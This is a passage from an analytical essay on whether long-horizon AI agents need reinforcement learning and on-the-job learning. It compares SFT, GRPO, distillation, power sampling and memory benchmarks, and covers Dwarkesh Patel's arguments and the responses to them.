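Part of the explanation is probably that SFT received little training. In the disaster experiment, SFT reached 80% on facts the model had never seen, so it can teach new facts. In the July comparison, it had about 16 updates, and its learning rate was the lowest of the methods that train the weights because the model collapsed at higher rates. The result may be due more to this limited training than to SFT itself.

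GRPO's gain was also small. With 50 test facts, each fact is worth two points, so 6.2 points is about three facts and 1.6 points is less than one. The researchers averaged over eight answers per question, which reduces random variation in the answers but not the effect of which 50 facts were in the test.

A model may have been able to guess many of the changed facts without reading the latest Wikipedia edits. In one example, it has to name a place twinned with São Paulo, and the expected answer is Buenos Aires, which a model might well suggest anyway. An edit can also record something that was true years before. GRPO can make a model give such answers more often, as RL did with factual questions in *Beyond Reasoning*.

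Scoring could also account for some of the gain. The program compared the words in each answer with those in the correct one and counted the answer as right if it scored at least 0.5. If the correct answer is "Aleppo", then "city of Aleppo, Syria" scores 0.4 and counts as wrong, while "Aleppo, Syria" scores 0.67 and counts as right. A model can therefore raise its score just by leaving words out. The cleaned version gives partial credit, but it still favours short answers.

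*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* doesn't state whether the 50 test facts were among the 500 training facts. If they were, some of GRPO's gain could come from learning individual facts. If they weren't, training could hardly have taught the model their new values, because one fact's new value doesn't reveal another's, so GRPO must have improved the model's guessing or its way of answering.

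The result therefore counts against the broad claim that RL can't improve a model's answers about a changing world. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a pass-or-fail reward is a poor way to teach a fact the model can't guess. A direct test would train a model on random four-digit codes with each method until it stopped improving, then ask for the codes using reworded questions. To refute the information argument, GRPO would have to teach the model the codes with a reasonable amount of training.

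### Noisy rewards and chains of actions

GRPO did badly when the reward was unreliable. In another of the July tests, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020. A share price can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the report, so the model often received a reward for a poor prediction and nothing for a sensible one. With GRPO, the model's accuracy dropped on both past and future years.

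SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it learned a weak but lasting pattern. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end of the series only 2020 was still in the future. So 62% probably means 31 correct answers out of 50, compared with 25 expected by chance. A model that mostly answered "up" could get the same score if more of those shares rose than fell.

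The invoice agent could face the same difficulty if its reward depends on whether a supplier complains. Suppliers may complain about correct payments, and they may not notice wrong ones for months. The bookkeeper's corrections would be a more reliable signal.

The July comparison also tested chains of actions in web applications, where each step depends on the one before. In Gmail, an agent might create a label, rename it and apply it to a message. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-weight model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. An 8-billion-weight model went from 0% to 40.0% after SFT on successful sessions recorded from a larger model, but the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The SFT result shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one before it starts work, but not that it can learn from its own work. The playbook came from the agent's own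 sessions, but the researchers held out no chains for testing when they built it.

### Gain instead of score

An agent can score high without having learned anything on the job. Suppose one invoice agent books 92% of invoices correctly, whether or not someone erases its notes before each invoice. Another books 70% correctly with its notes and 40% without them. Only the second agent has learned from its work, although the first is more useful to the company.

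It might seem enough to compare an agent's later results with its first attempts. But the later invoices may be easier, perhaps because the difficult suppliers all billed in January. A better baseline is the same agent on the same invoice, with no memory of earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define gain this way and divide it by the room for improvement:

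$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with experience}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. The agent that improves from 40% to 70% has a gain of 30/60, or 50%, and the agent that stays at 92% has a gain of zero.

The benchmark covers six domains: programming, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and a strategic game. The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. In the database tasks, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. Table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes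 formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong, much as the merchant's code does in week six.

Asawa and colleagues tested models released between December 2025 and April 2026. The simplest system kept the whole history in the context window while it fitted. Others wrote notes, kept an ACE playbook or used Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. The table shows selected results, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain.

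| System | Model | Gain | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

The best system got about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for notes and ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history. Agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An invoice agent that did this would keep using 4100 after week six.

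The benchmark also measures gain on the first task after a change separately from gain on the tasks that follow. Gain on the first task depends on reusing older knowledge, while on later tasks the agent can learn from new feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes did best on the first task after a change but adapted less well afterwards. Systems that kept the full history, and Anthropic's Claude Code, generally adapted quickly. A note made in week one may therefore help with a new kind of invoice but slow the agent down when the accounts change.

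An agent can have a high gain because it performs poorly without its memory, so a company would need to look at overall reward as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes had a gain of 18.2%, but its overall reward was only slightly above that of GPT-5.4 with no memory. Each series in the benchmark has at most 90 tasks, far fewer than six months of invoices, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the model's weights.

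### Whether later tasks can use earlier lessons

An agent can show little gain because its earlier tasks didn't help with the later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore design series of tasks in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. They compare these with ordinary series, which don't guarantee such reuse, across programming, research and language tasks. In a series designed for reuse, the invoice agent might work out a supplier's discount rule in one task and need it to check a disputed bill five tasks later.

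The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from poor ones, while the controlled series showed clearer differences in how well the designs learned new lessons. On ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues also built MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before saving them. They evaluated only agents that keep their lessons outside the weights, so neither AGENTCL nor *Continual Learning Bench* can show whether training the weights would work better.

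Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that when an agent repaired software in several recurring families of tasks, an instruction learned from one family could hurt its work on another. Across 27 series of tasks in random order, storing and retrieving instructions by family improved average performance by 0.063 compared with one shared memory, and by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no updates. Similarly, an invoice agent could wrongly apply a lesson about delivery charges to payroll.

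Results were better on MetaClaw, a test in which later sessions can reuse rules from earlier ones. *SCLATE* (2026) reports results for ten models over 346 rounds, and every kind of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains with 100 linked tasks each, found that working through tasks in order usually helps, though the benefit varies widely between models and domains. Memory seems to help most when the work repeats in ways the agent can recognise, as much bookkeeping does.

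### Weight updates in a working service

Some systems already update their weights from use, including Cursor's, which learn from users' reactions. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that updates an agent's weights during deployment, while applications still use it through an ordinary chat interface. On one adversarial task, the system transferred more of what it learned to new cases than in-context learning did, and forgot less. One task is too few to show that weight updates are better in general, but *Continual Learning Bench* still lacks a direct comparison of this kind.

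A single company would also have trouble collecting enough examples. One stage of the July comparison used 500 examples. If the bookkeeper corrects two of the invoice agent's 50 invoices each day, collecting that many would take 250 working days, or about a year, which is twice as long as the agent's job lasts.

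## Whether capable long-horizon agents need reinforcement learning

Even an agent that learns on the job starts with the abilities it had at release. In agents whose developers publish their methods, some of those abilities came from RL. Whether RL was necessary depends on what "necessary" means. It could mean that no other method would work even in principle, that no other method is practical, or that every capable agent so far has gone through RL. The last claim could be true while the other two are false, because a company that can afford RL will add it even if it raises benchmark scores by only a few points.

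### Small errors over many steps

The usual argument for RL starts from how errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and can't be repaired, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. It therefore has about a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or 693 steps at 99.9%. An invoice agent that takes ten steps per invoice and handles 50 invoices a day would reach step 693 on its second day.

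Both assumptions are pessimistic. A wrong code on one invoice doesn't make the next one wrong, and an agent can check its own work. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, an agent that gets 99% of steps right does about as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing. So long tasks require either very reliable steps or a good way of repairing mistakes, but the arithmetic doesn't show that only RL can provide them.

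### Learning from an expert's examples

Another argument for reinforcement learning is that copying an expert doesn't teach an agent to repair its own mistakes. If a bookkeeper never pays a bill twice, recordings of her work won't show how to get the money back. If an agent trained on those recordings then pays a bill twice, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to go wrong again.

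Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on this effect:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost over a task of $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, the learner's is $\pi$, and $\epsilon$ is how often the learner departs from the expert in situations the expert would meet. $T$ is squared because, in the worst case, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, a learner that never recovers makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 19 in 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. A learner that recovers at once averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

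Ross and colleagues also offer a remedy, called DAgger, that uses no reward. The learner attempts the task, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by an amount that grows only as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small for a misfiled invoice but may be enormous for a large payment to a fraudster, in which case DAgger offers little protection.

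Later theory shows that the gap between an imitator and the expert doesn't always grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this growth, even if the learner can question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) identifies assumptions under which plain imitation does avoid it. The learner must train with the loss that SFT normally uses, be able to represent the expert's policy, and use one policy throughout the task. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. The gap then grows at most in proportion to the task's length, and it doesn't grow at all if the total reward has a fixed maximum. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners did no worse on longer tasks.

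A language model uses the same weights at every step, which fits the more favourable setting. But a small model may be unable to represent everything a larger expert does, and experts don't always act the same way. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert's actions are partly random, error can again grow with the square of the task's length. Imitation errors can therefore compound badly over a long task, but a developer can't determine from theory alone whether they will.

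### Goals and general ability

Sutton argues that imitation supplies neither a goal nor a test of success, an objection that has little to do with error rates. He told Sequoia Capital that having a goal is "a central part of the mind". An agent that copies how a bookkeeper pays a supplier can compare its actions with hers, but the comparison doesn't show whether the supplier received the money.

This is a fair description of the training signal, but a less convincing one of the resulting agent. A prompt can state a goal, and a model trained on a lot of text about bookkeeping can check the bank account to see whether a payment arrived. The objection is strongest where no expert knows a good method, because the agent then has nobody to copy and needs some measure of success to find one.

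Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI online, argues that pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while RL gives it deep ability in narrow skills that developers choose by hand. He takes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of how far RL can improve a single skill. After seeing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, he is somewhat confident that pretraining at the scale available in 2026 won't make models good enough at in-context learning to get around their other weaknesses. He concludes that AGI before about 2029 to 2031 will require some general form of RL.

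The two models are indirect evidence, because both had further training after pretraining. AGI is a much higher standard than six months of competent bookkeeping, so Nesov could be right about AGI even if a narrower long-horizon agent needs no RL.

### A teacher in place of a reward

In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model grades every token of the student model's own attempts. The student still learns by practicing, as in RL, but from the teacher's grades instead of a reward. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, likens RL to playing chess without a coach, SFT to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves.

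As in SDFT, the grade for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student assigns a token a probability of 60% and the teacher assigns it 1%, the grade is −4.1. In one wrong solution, the phrases that led to the error received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

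Thinking Machines cites a comparison by the Qwen3 developers. After SFT, a model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation, used instead of RL, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. For mathematics, then, a developer with a good teacher model can skip RL on the student and get a better result in about a tenth of the processor time.

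However, the teacher usually owes some of its ability to RL. In its own replication, Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with RL, as the teacher. In another experiment, it trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Thinking Machines thinks this is because most of the computation in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, which takes little computation to copy once found.

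*DeepSeek-V4* describes the same division of labour on a larger scale, in which RL trains the specialists and distillation merges them. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token, because grading only the token the student chose often made training unstable. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post separate from the Thinking Machines article, summarises research that found grading only the chosen token brittle on long tasks. The savings from distillation may therefore be smaller for agents than for competition mathematics.

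One could also classify on-policy distillation as RL, since the teacher's grade works as a reward. Thinking Machines says that an existing RL program may need only a one-line change to run it. In that case the method isn't an alternative to RL, but the developer still doesn't have to define and check success.

### Training on successful runs

A developer can also collect work sessions, keep those that succeeded and use them for SFT. Nothing in the training step looks like RL, but the decision about which sessions to keep depends on success. If the sessions are the model's own, the resemblance is very close. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy gradient for a single task is

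$$\nabla_\theta J = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\big|\, \text{success}\big]$$

where $p$ is the success rate. Apart from the factor $p$, this is the direction of an SFT update on the model's successful attempts, provided they are fresh. Supervised training on a model's own successes is thus a simple kind of RL that ignores what the failures could teach.

More often, the sessions come from another model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an SFT collection of about 430,000 sessions of software repair, search, office work and other agent tasks, most of them generated by GLM-5.2. The student model then doesn't learn from its own attempts, and any RL used to train GLM-5.2 would affect it through the examples.

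SFT alone can still produce a capable agent. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) trained three base models with the same SFT on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The table compares the results with publicly reported scores for the same models.

| Base model | After SFT alone | Publicly reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% |
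| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The public versions went through their makers' post-training, which presumably included RL. They score 7 to 10 points higher, though differences in the test set-up could explain some of the gap. An agent that repairs 61% of these faults is still fairly capable. However, the SFT data came from an internal collection, so RL-trained models may have written much of it.

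### Better sampling from the same model

Every substitute for reinforcement learning so far may depend on reward somewhere. Power sampling is the strongest candidate for an exception, because it uses neither a reward nor further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete response to a power, usually 4, and rescale the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 40% and six others 10% each. Afterwards, the most likely answer has a probability of 98% and each of the others 0.4%. This helps if the most likely answer is correct, but if one of the other six is correct, the model will now almost never give it.

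Listing every possible response is impossible, so the method picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for GRPO. On programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO-trained model, which had trained only on mathematics. Test results guided the choice of the power, but tuning a single number leaves limited room for overfitting.

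On harder problems, however, power sampling did little or no better than simpler methods. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6% and ordinary sampling 10.0%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. Across 120 problems from four years, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

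Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each solution, but replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. So the base model could write most of each solution, but it needed a small share of tokens from a model trained with RL to recover most of the gain.

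For agents, power sampling has two further problems. The first is the number of tokens it uses. With Karan and Du's settings, it used 8.84 times as many tokens as normal on mathematics, and this multiple grows in proportion to the length of the response. For a million-token response, it would be about 13,000. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra tokens by redrafting mainly where the model is uncertain. The second problem is that an agent can't redraft some actions once it has taken them, such as a payment the bank has already sent. It could still use power sampling while thinking about its next step, or in a simulation that can be reset, but Karan and Du tested neither.

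### Better prompts

Methods that evolve prompts, such as GEPA, can also improve an agent without changing its weights, as RELAI's tests on command-line tasks showed. Like reinforcement learning, GEPA uses the agent's own attempts and favours what scores best, in this case by keeping the highest-scoring prompts. But it doesn't use policy gradients, and it produces text that people can read.

A prompt can even hold much of what RL taught another copy of the model. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), researchers froze models that had not yet been trained with RL, then trained a prompt to make each model imitate its RL-trained version. The prompt consisted of 256 vectors, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words. In five of the comparisons, it recovered between 88% and 129% of RL's gain. Like the earlier result with 13 trained numbers, this shows that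 a small set of numbers can hold RL's effect, but the prompt had an RL-trained model to copy.

The substitutes differ in where reward enters and in whether the model learns from its own attempts.

| Substitute | Where reward enters | Whose attempts the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nowhere, but an expert has to label the learner's steps | Its own |
| On-policy distillation | Usually through a teacher that had RL | Its own |
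| SFT on another model's successful runs | Through the selection, and often the other model's training | The other model's |
| SFT on the model's own successful runs | Through the selection | Its own |
| Power sampling | Nowhere | Nobody's, since there is no training |
| Prompt evolution | Through the scores that decide which prompts survive | Its own |

### Agents before and after reinforcement learning

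Mathematics problems are a poor proxy for long tasks, so comparisons on agent tasks matter more. Several technical reports on open-weight models give results for the same agent before and after RL.

*SWE-Master* (2026) trained software agents with SFT, then with RL. On SWE-bench Verified, RL raised an agent with 4 billion weights from 27.6% to 33.4% and one with 32 billion from 57.8% to 61.4%. When the larger agent could make eight attempts at each fault, the SFT version reached 70.2% and the RL version 70.8%, so extra attempts cut RL's advantage from 3.6 points to 0.6. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a larger gain from RL, which took a Qwen model from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on software faults in several programming languages.

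The benefit also depends on how much the agent has left to learn. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) used RL to add 20.2 points on SWE-bench Verified to a model with 9 billion weights, but only 1.2 points to one with 27 billion. The researchers note that the larger model, which finished at 84.2%, was close to the test's ceiling, and it gained 7.7 points on a newer set of command-line tasks. Both models had already been through extensive post-training, so these gains measure the value of additional RL. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), models learned where to click on a screen, and RL added only one or two points to SFT on high-quality human examples. That task takes a single step, though, so errors have little chance to compound.

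*Salesforce Koa* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it applied SFT and RL to the same starting model. On multi-turn tool use, SFT lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, while RL raised it to 59.5%. On a mostly single-turn test of customer-relations work, SFT did slightly better than RL. These results fit the idea that imitation suffers more as tasks get longer. But the starting model had already been through RL, and the researchers warn that the result might differ for a model that hadn't.

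RL sometimes fails without SFT. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with agent RL, without SFT first, solved 1.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified. SFT followed by RL gave the best results. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests to expose software faults. Additional SFT brought smaller and smaller gains, and the agent ended that stage at 39.6%. RL then raised this to 62.2%, but when RL started from the original model, reward stayed low. For small agents like these, examples to imitate seem about as necessary as RL.

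### What changes over the course of a task

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) swapped agents mid-task to find the source of RL's advantage. One agent started the task, a program restored the exact situation it reached, and another agent finished. They used SFT and RL versions of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on travel planning and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table gives success rates, which for ALFWorld come from chores in unfamiliar rooms.

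| Agent that starts | Agent that finishes | Travel planning | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| SFT | RL | 29.4% | 12.5% |
| RL | SFT | 38.9% | 48.3% |
| RL | RL | 58.9% | 79.2% |

For the chores, the swap happened when the task was exactly two actions from completion. The SFT agent reached that point in 13.3% of its runs and the RL agent in 82.5%. Starting from identical copies of 115 such situations, the SFT agent finished 56.5% of them and the RL agent 95.7%. So the RL agent was better both at reaching that point and at finishing from it.

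The failures resemble those that imitation theory predicts. Nearly every SFT run that never came within two actions of success got stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. More time didn't make up for this, since the RL agent came that close more often in eight actions than the SFT agent did in 48. This is the most direct evidence here that RL helps agents avoid or escape dead ends. But it comes from only 30 household tasks, which take minutes rather than months, and each agent ran each task four times.

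### Reward or practice

RL is not necessary in principle. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and its input, so any other training method that arrives at the same weights produces the same agent. DAgger can train an agent without reward if a good enough expert can label everything the learner does. The invoice agent would take about 60,000 steps in six months, at ten steps per invoice, so labelling them all would be very laborious. DAgger also needs repeated rounds of practice.

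The historical claim that capable long-horizon agents were trained with RL is roughly true of the leading models with published recipes, if RL anywhere in a model's ancestry counts. It is not clearly true if each model must itself have been trained with RL, because the SFT-only agents in *Before They Can Solve* work fairly well. Outsiders can't check the claim for the best-known commercial agents. Even if it is true of every capable agent, it mainly describes what companies chose to do.

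The evidence best supports a limited version of the claim that capable long-horizon agents need RL in practice. If a better agent is available, a developer can copy it, often more cheaply than by running RL. But to go beyond every available teacher, the developer needs another way to find out which attempts work, and RL is the main method that has done this at scale. Selecting successful runs or prompts can also work, but it uses reward in another form.

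Training a model on its own attempts seems to matter separately from reward. Starting from a model that had already learned from 400,000 worked examples, Thinking Machines raised its AIME score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts of on-policy distillation. It estimates that reaching 70% by continuing SFT would have taken about 2 million examples in total. A stronger model supplied the guidance in both methods, and the main difference was that distillation used the student's own attempts while SFT used a stronger model's. In the Qwen3 comparison, RL and distillation both used the student's own attempts, and replacing the reward with a teacher improved the result.

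Both comparisons come from mathematics, and the SFT figure is an extrapolation. The agent studies mostly compare SFT with RL, which adds both reward and practice, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A developer could separate them by training copies of one model on tasks of several hundred steps in four ways, pairing either the model's own attempts or another model's with feedback from either a teacher or a success check. On present evidence, agents seem to need practice on their own attempts with informative feedback. Reward is one source of that feedback, and it becomes hard to replace when no teacher is good enough.

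## Whether reinforcement learning is enough for long-horizon agents

Even if a developer needs RL to surpass the best available teacher, more RL may not produce an agent that can hold a job for months. In his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel thinks the leading laboratories are betting that training a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of artificial environments will teach it general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

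Patel doubts that this will work. His argument runs through essays from June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, and goes roughly like this:

1. Much of what a job requires comes to light only on the job, and it differs from one employer to the next.
2. RL needs tasks that a program can check and that many copies of the model can attempt from the same starting point. Much real work offers neither.
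3. A model with frozen weights loses what it learns while working.
4. More RL before release will therefore not produce an agent that does whole jobs as well as an experienced person.

The conclusion also depends on whether broad RL training can make a model so good at learning from its context window that it could pick up a job it had never practised. Patel calls this an open empirical question.

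### What a job reveals only once it has begun

Patel's evidence starts with his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for it, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, so he blamed the results on the models never improving with practice. His human editors improved by noticing small things themselves and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of their work.

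In December 2025 Patel added an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agrees that one could train such a model, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task is different too, so somebody would have to build a new training process each time. He concludes that no fixed set of skills, trained in advance, can automate even a single job.

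The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve the podcast problem, and that a model could probably run the training itself. He thinks companies just haven't made this into an easy product. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Greenblatt and suggests the even simpler approach of filling the context window with well-chosen examples of Patel's past edits. Both men accept that the information has to come from the job, but they dispute that an agent needs anything more elaborate than examples and corrections to use it.

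Mowshowitz also considers the comparison with employees unfair, because people need so much training. Many new employees take years to become worth their pay, and a doctor in the United States needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency. He cites an estimate from the language model Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of the learning done on the job. A model's guess is weak evidence, but he is right that hardly anyone has put comparable effort into a single AI worker. The estimate also supports Patel's argument, because if people still have that much to learn on the job after all their schooling, jobs require a lot that schooling doesn't teach.

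AI laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. Patel's December essay argues that this makes little sense if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. However, a laboratory could reasonably pay for these environments and still expect models to learn on the job soon, because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but replies that people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

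### Work that nobody can replay

In June 2026, Patel was puzzled that agents had improved much more slowly at computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, than at programming. The results are easy to check, since an item, for example, has either been ordered or not. He partly blames the small amount of good visual data in pretraining and the speed at which video fills the context window. His main explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in a simulator that always starts from the same state. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise the checkout on Amazon's website because Amazon would detect and block them.

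Developers can get around this by building imitations of Slack, Gmail and other common applications. Patel concedes this, and expects rapid progress once models can write accurate imitations themselves. So progress can stall until somebody builds a simulator, but computer use is not a lasting obstacle to RL.

For other work, it may be impossible to build an adequate simulator. Patel asks how one would train a model to build a company, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. One of his examples is Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign in Texas. A GRPO group of eight attempts would require running that campaign eight times with the same voters and opponent. A real campaign takes months and produces one result, and nobody can rerun it with a single speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered.

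A developer could simulate the voters, and a model would probably learn something useful about budgets and schedules. It might also learn to win over simulated voters who don't react the way real Texans would. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton and Javed apply their big world hypothesis to simulators as well as agents, which supports this worry. How much this matters depends on the job. For example, artificial invoices can closely resemble real ones because the rules of bookkeeping are mostly written down.

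Mowshowitz would divide a long job into parts that a program can check. Patel's example of a hard task is preparing a small company's taxes, where an agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. But the job consists of finding receipts, classifying expenses and filling in fields, and each of these gives quick feedback. People also rarely work for hours without checking anything. Dividing the job works well for taxes but poorly for an election, because a speech can pass every check for grammar, length and accuracy and still lose votes.

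That leaves generalisation, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on most. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, recorded in early 2026, he compares RL with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, a model would continue the pattern by doing a crude linear regression. Amodei says RL training is now broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to code to many other tasks. He says the training environments are meant to produce general ability, so they don't have to cover every skill.

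He told Patel that substantial generalisation from checkable to uncheckable tasks was already visible, but gave no measurements. He still had a little doubt about whether AI could plan a mission to Mars, make a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or write a novel.

Patel sees a sign of weaker generalisation in another of Amodei's remarks, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when serving long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into it. The remark is weak evidence because it is about amounts of text, and a project can be long without filling a context window. The *No Reset* experiments are more direct evidence. The drop in reliability without resets supports Patel, but the gains from RL on whole sequences, even on unfamiliar kinds of task, support Amodei.

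### What survives the end of a session

When Patel writes an essay with a language model, he rewrites its bad paragraphs and shows the model his versions. Its suggestions become good after about four paragraphs, but it loses its grasp of his style when the session ends. He has also seen Claude Code undo an improvement they had made together because the compaction summary left out the reason for it.

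Patel compares teaching an AI through written notes to teaching the saxophone by letter. One student tries once and fails, then another who has never played reads notes on the first one's mistakes and takes a turn. Patel thinks no series of notes would let a later student play well on the first try. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) concludes more generally that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next.

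Mowshowitz suggests that the agent could avoid losing the improvement by explaining it in a comment next to the code, where a model will read the explanation whenever it considers removing the improvement. He responds to the saxophone example by saying that a model can receive millions of tokens of notes and build new tools, and that a teacher can send in the same student, in the same state, as often as necessary. He is confident that, given the physical equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

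The saxophone example exaggerates the problem in two ways. Playing is a physical skill that is hard to convey in words, and each student starts as a complete beginner. A language model starts each session with everything it learned in training, so it is more like an experienced player reading notes on an unfamiliar piece. Notes should therefore be enough to convey many of the bookkeeper's preferences, though perhaps not her sense of when an invoice looks wrong. Byrnes would go further and say that notes cannot convey a long chain of new concepts at all.

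A large enough context window might make notes unnecessary. At 100,000 tokens a day, the invoice agent's work over 130 working days comes to 13 million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a one-million-token window would reach 13 million in about nine months. At threefold a year, it would take a little over two years. The longest windows don't seem to have grown thirtyfold a year recently. Transformer says Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it calls an old flagship, has a two-million-token window, while NVIDIA's model from June 2026 has one million.

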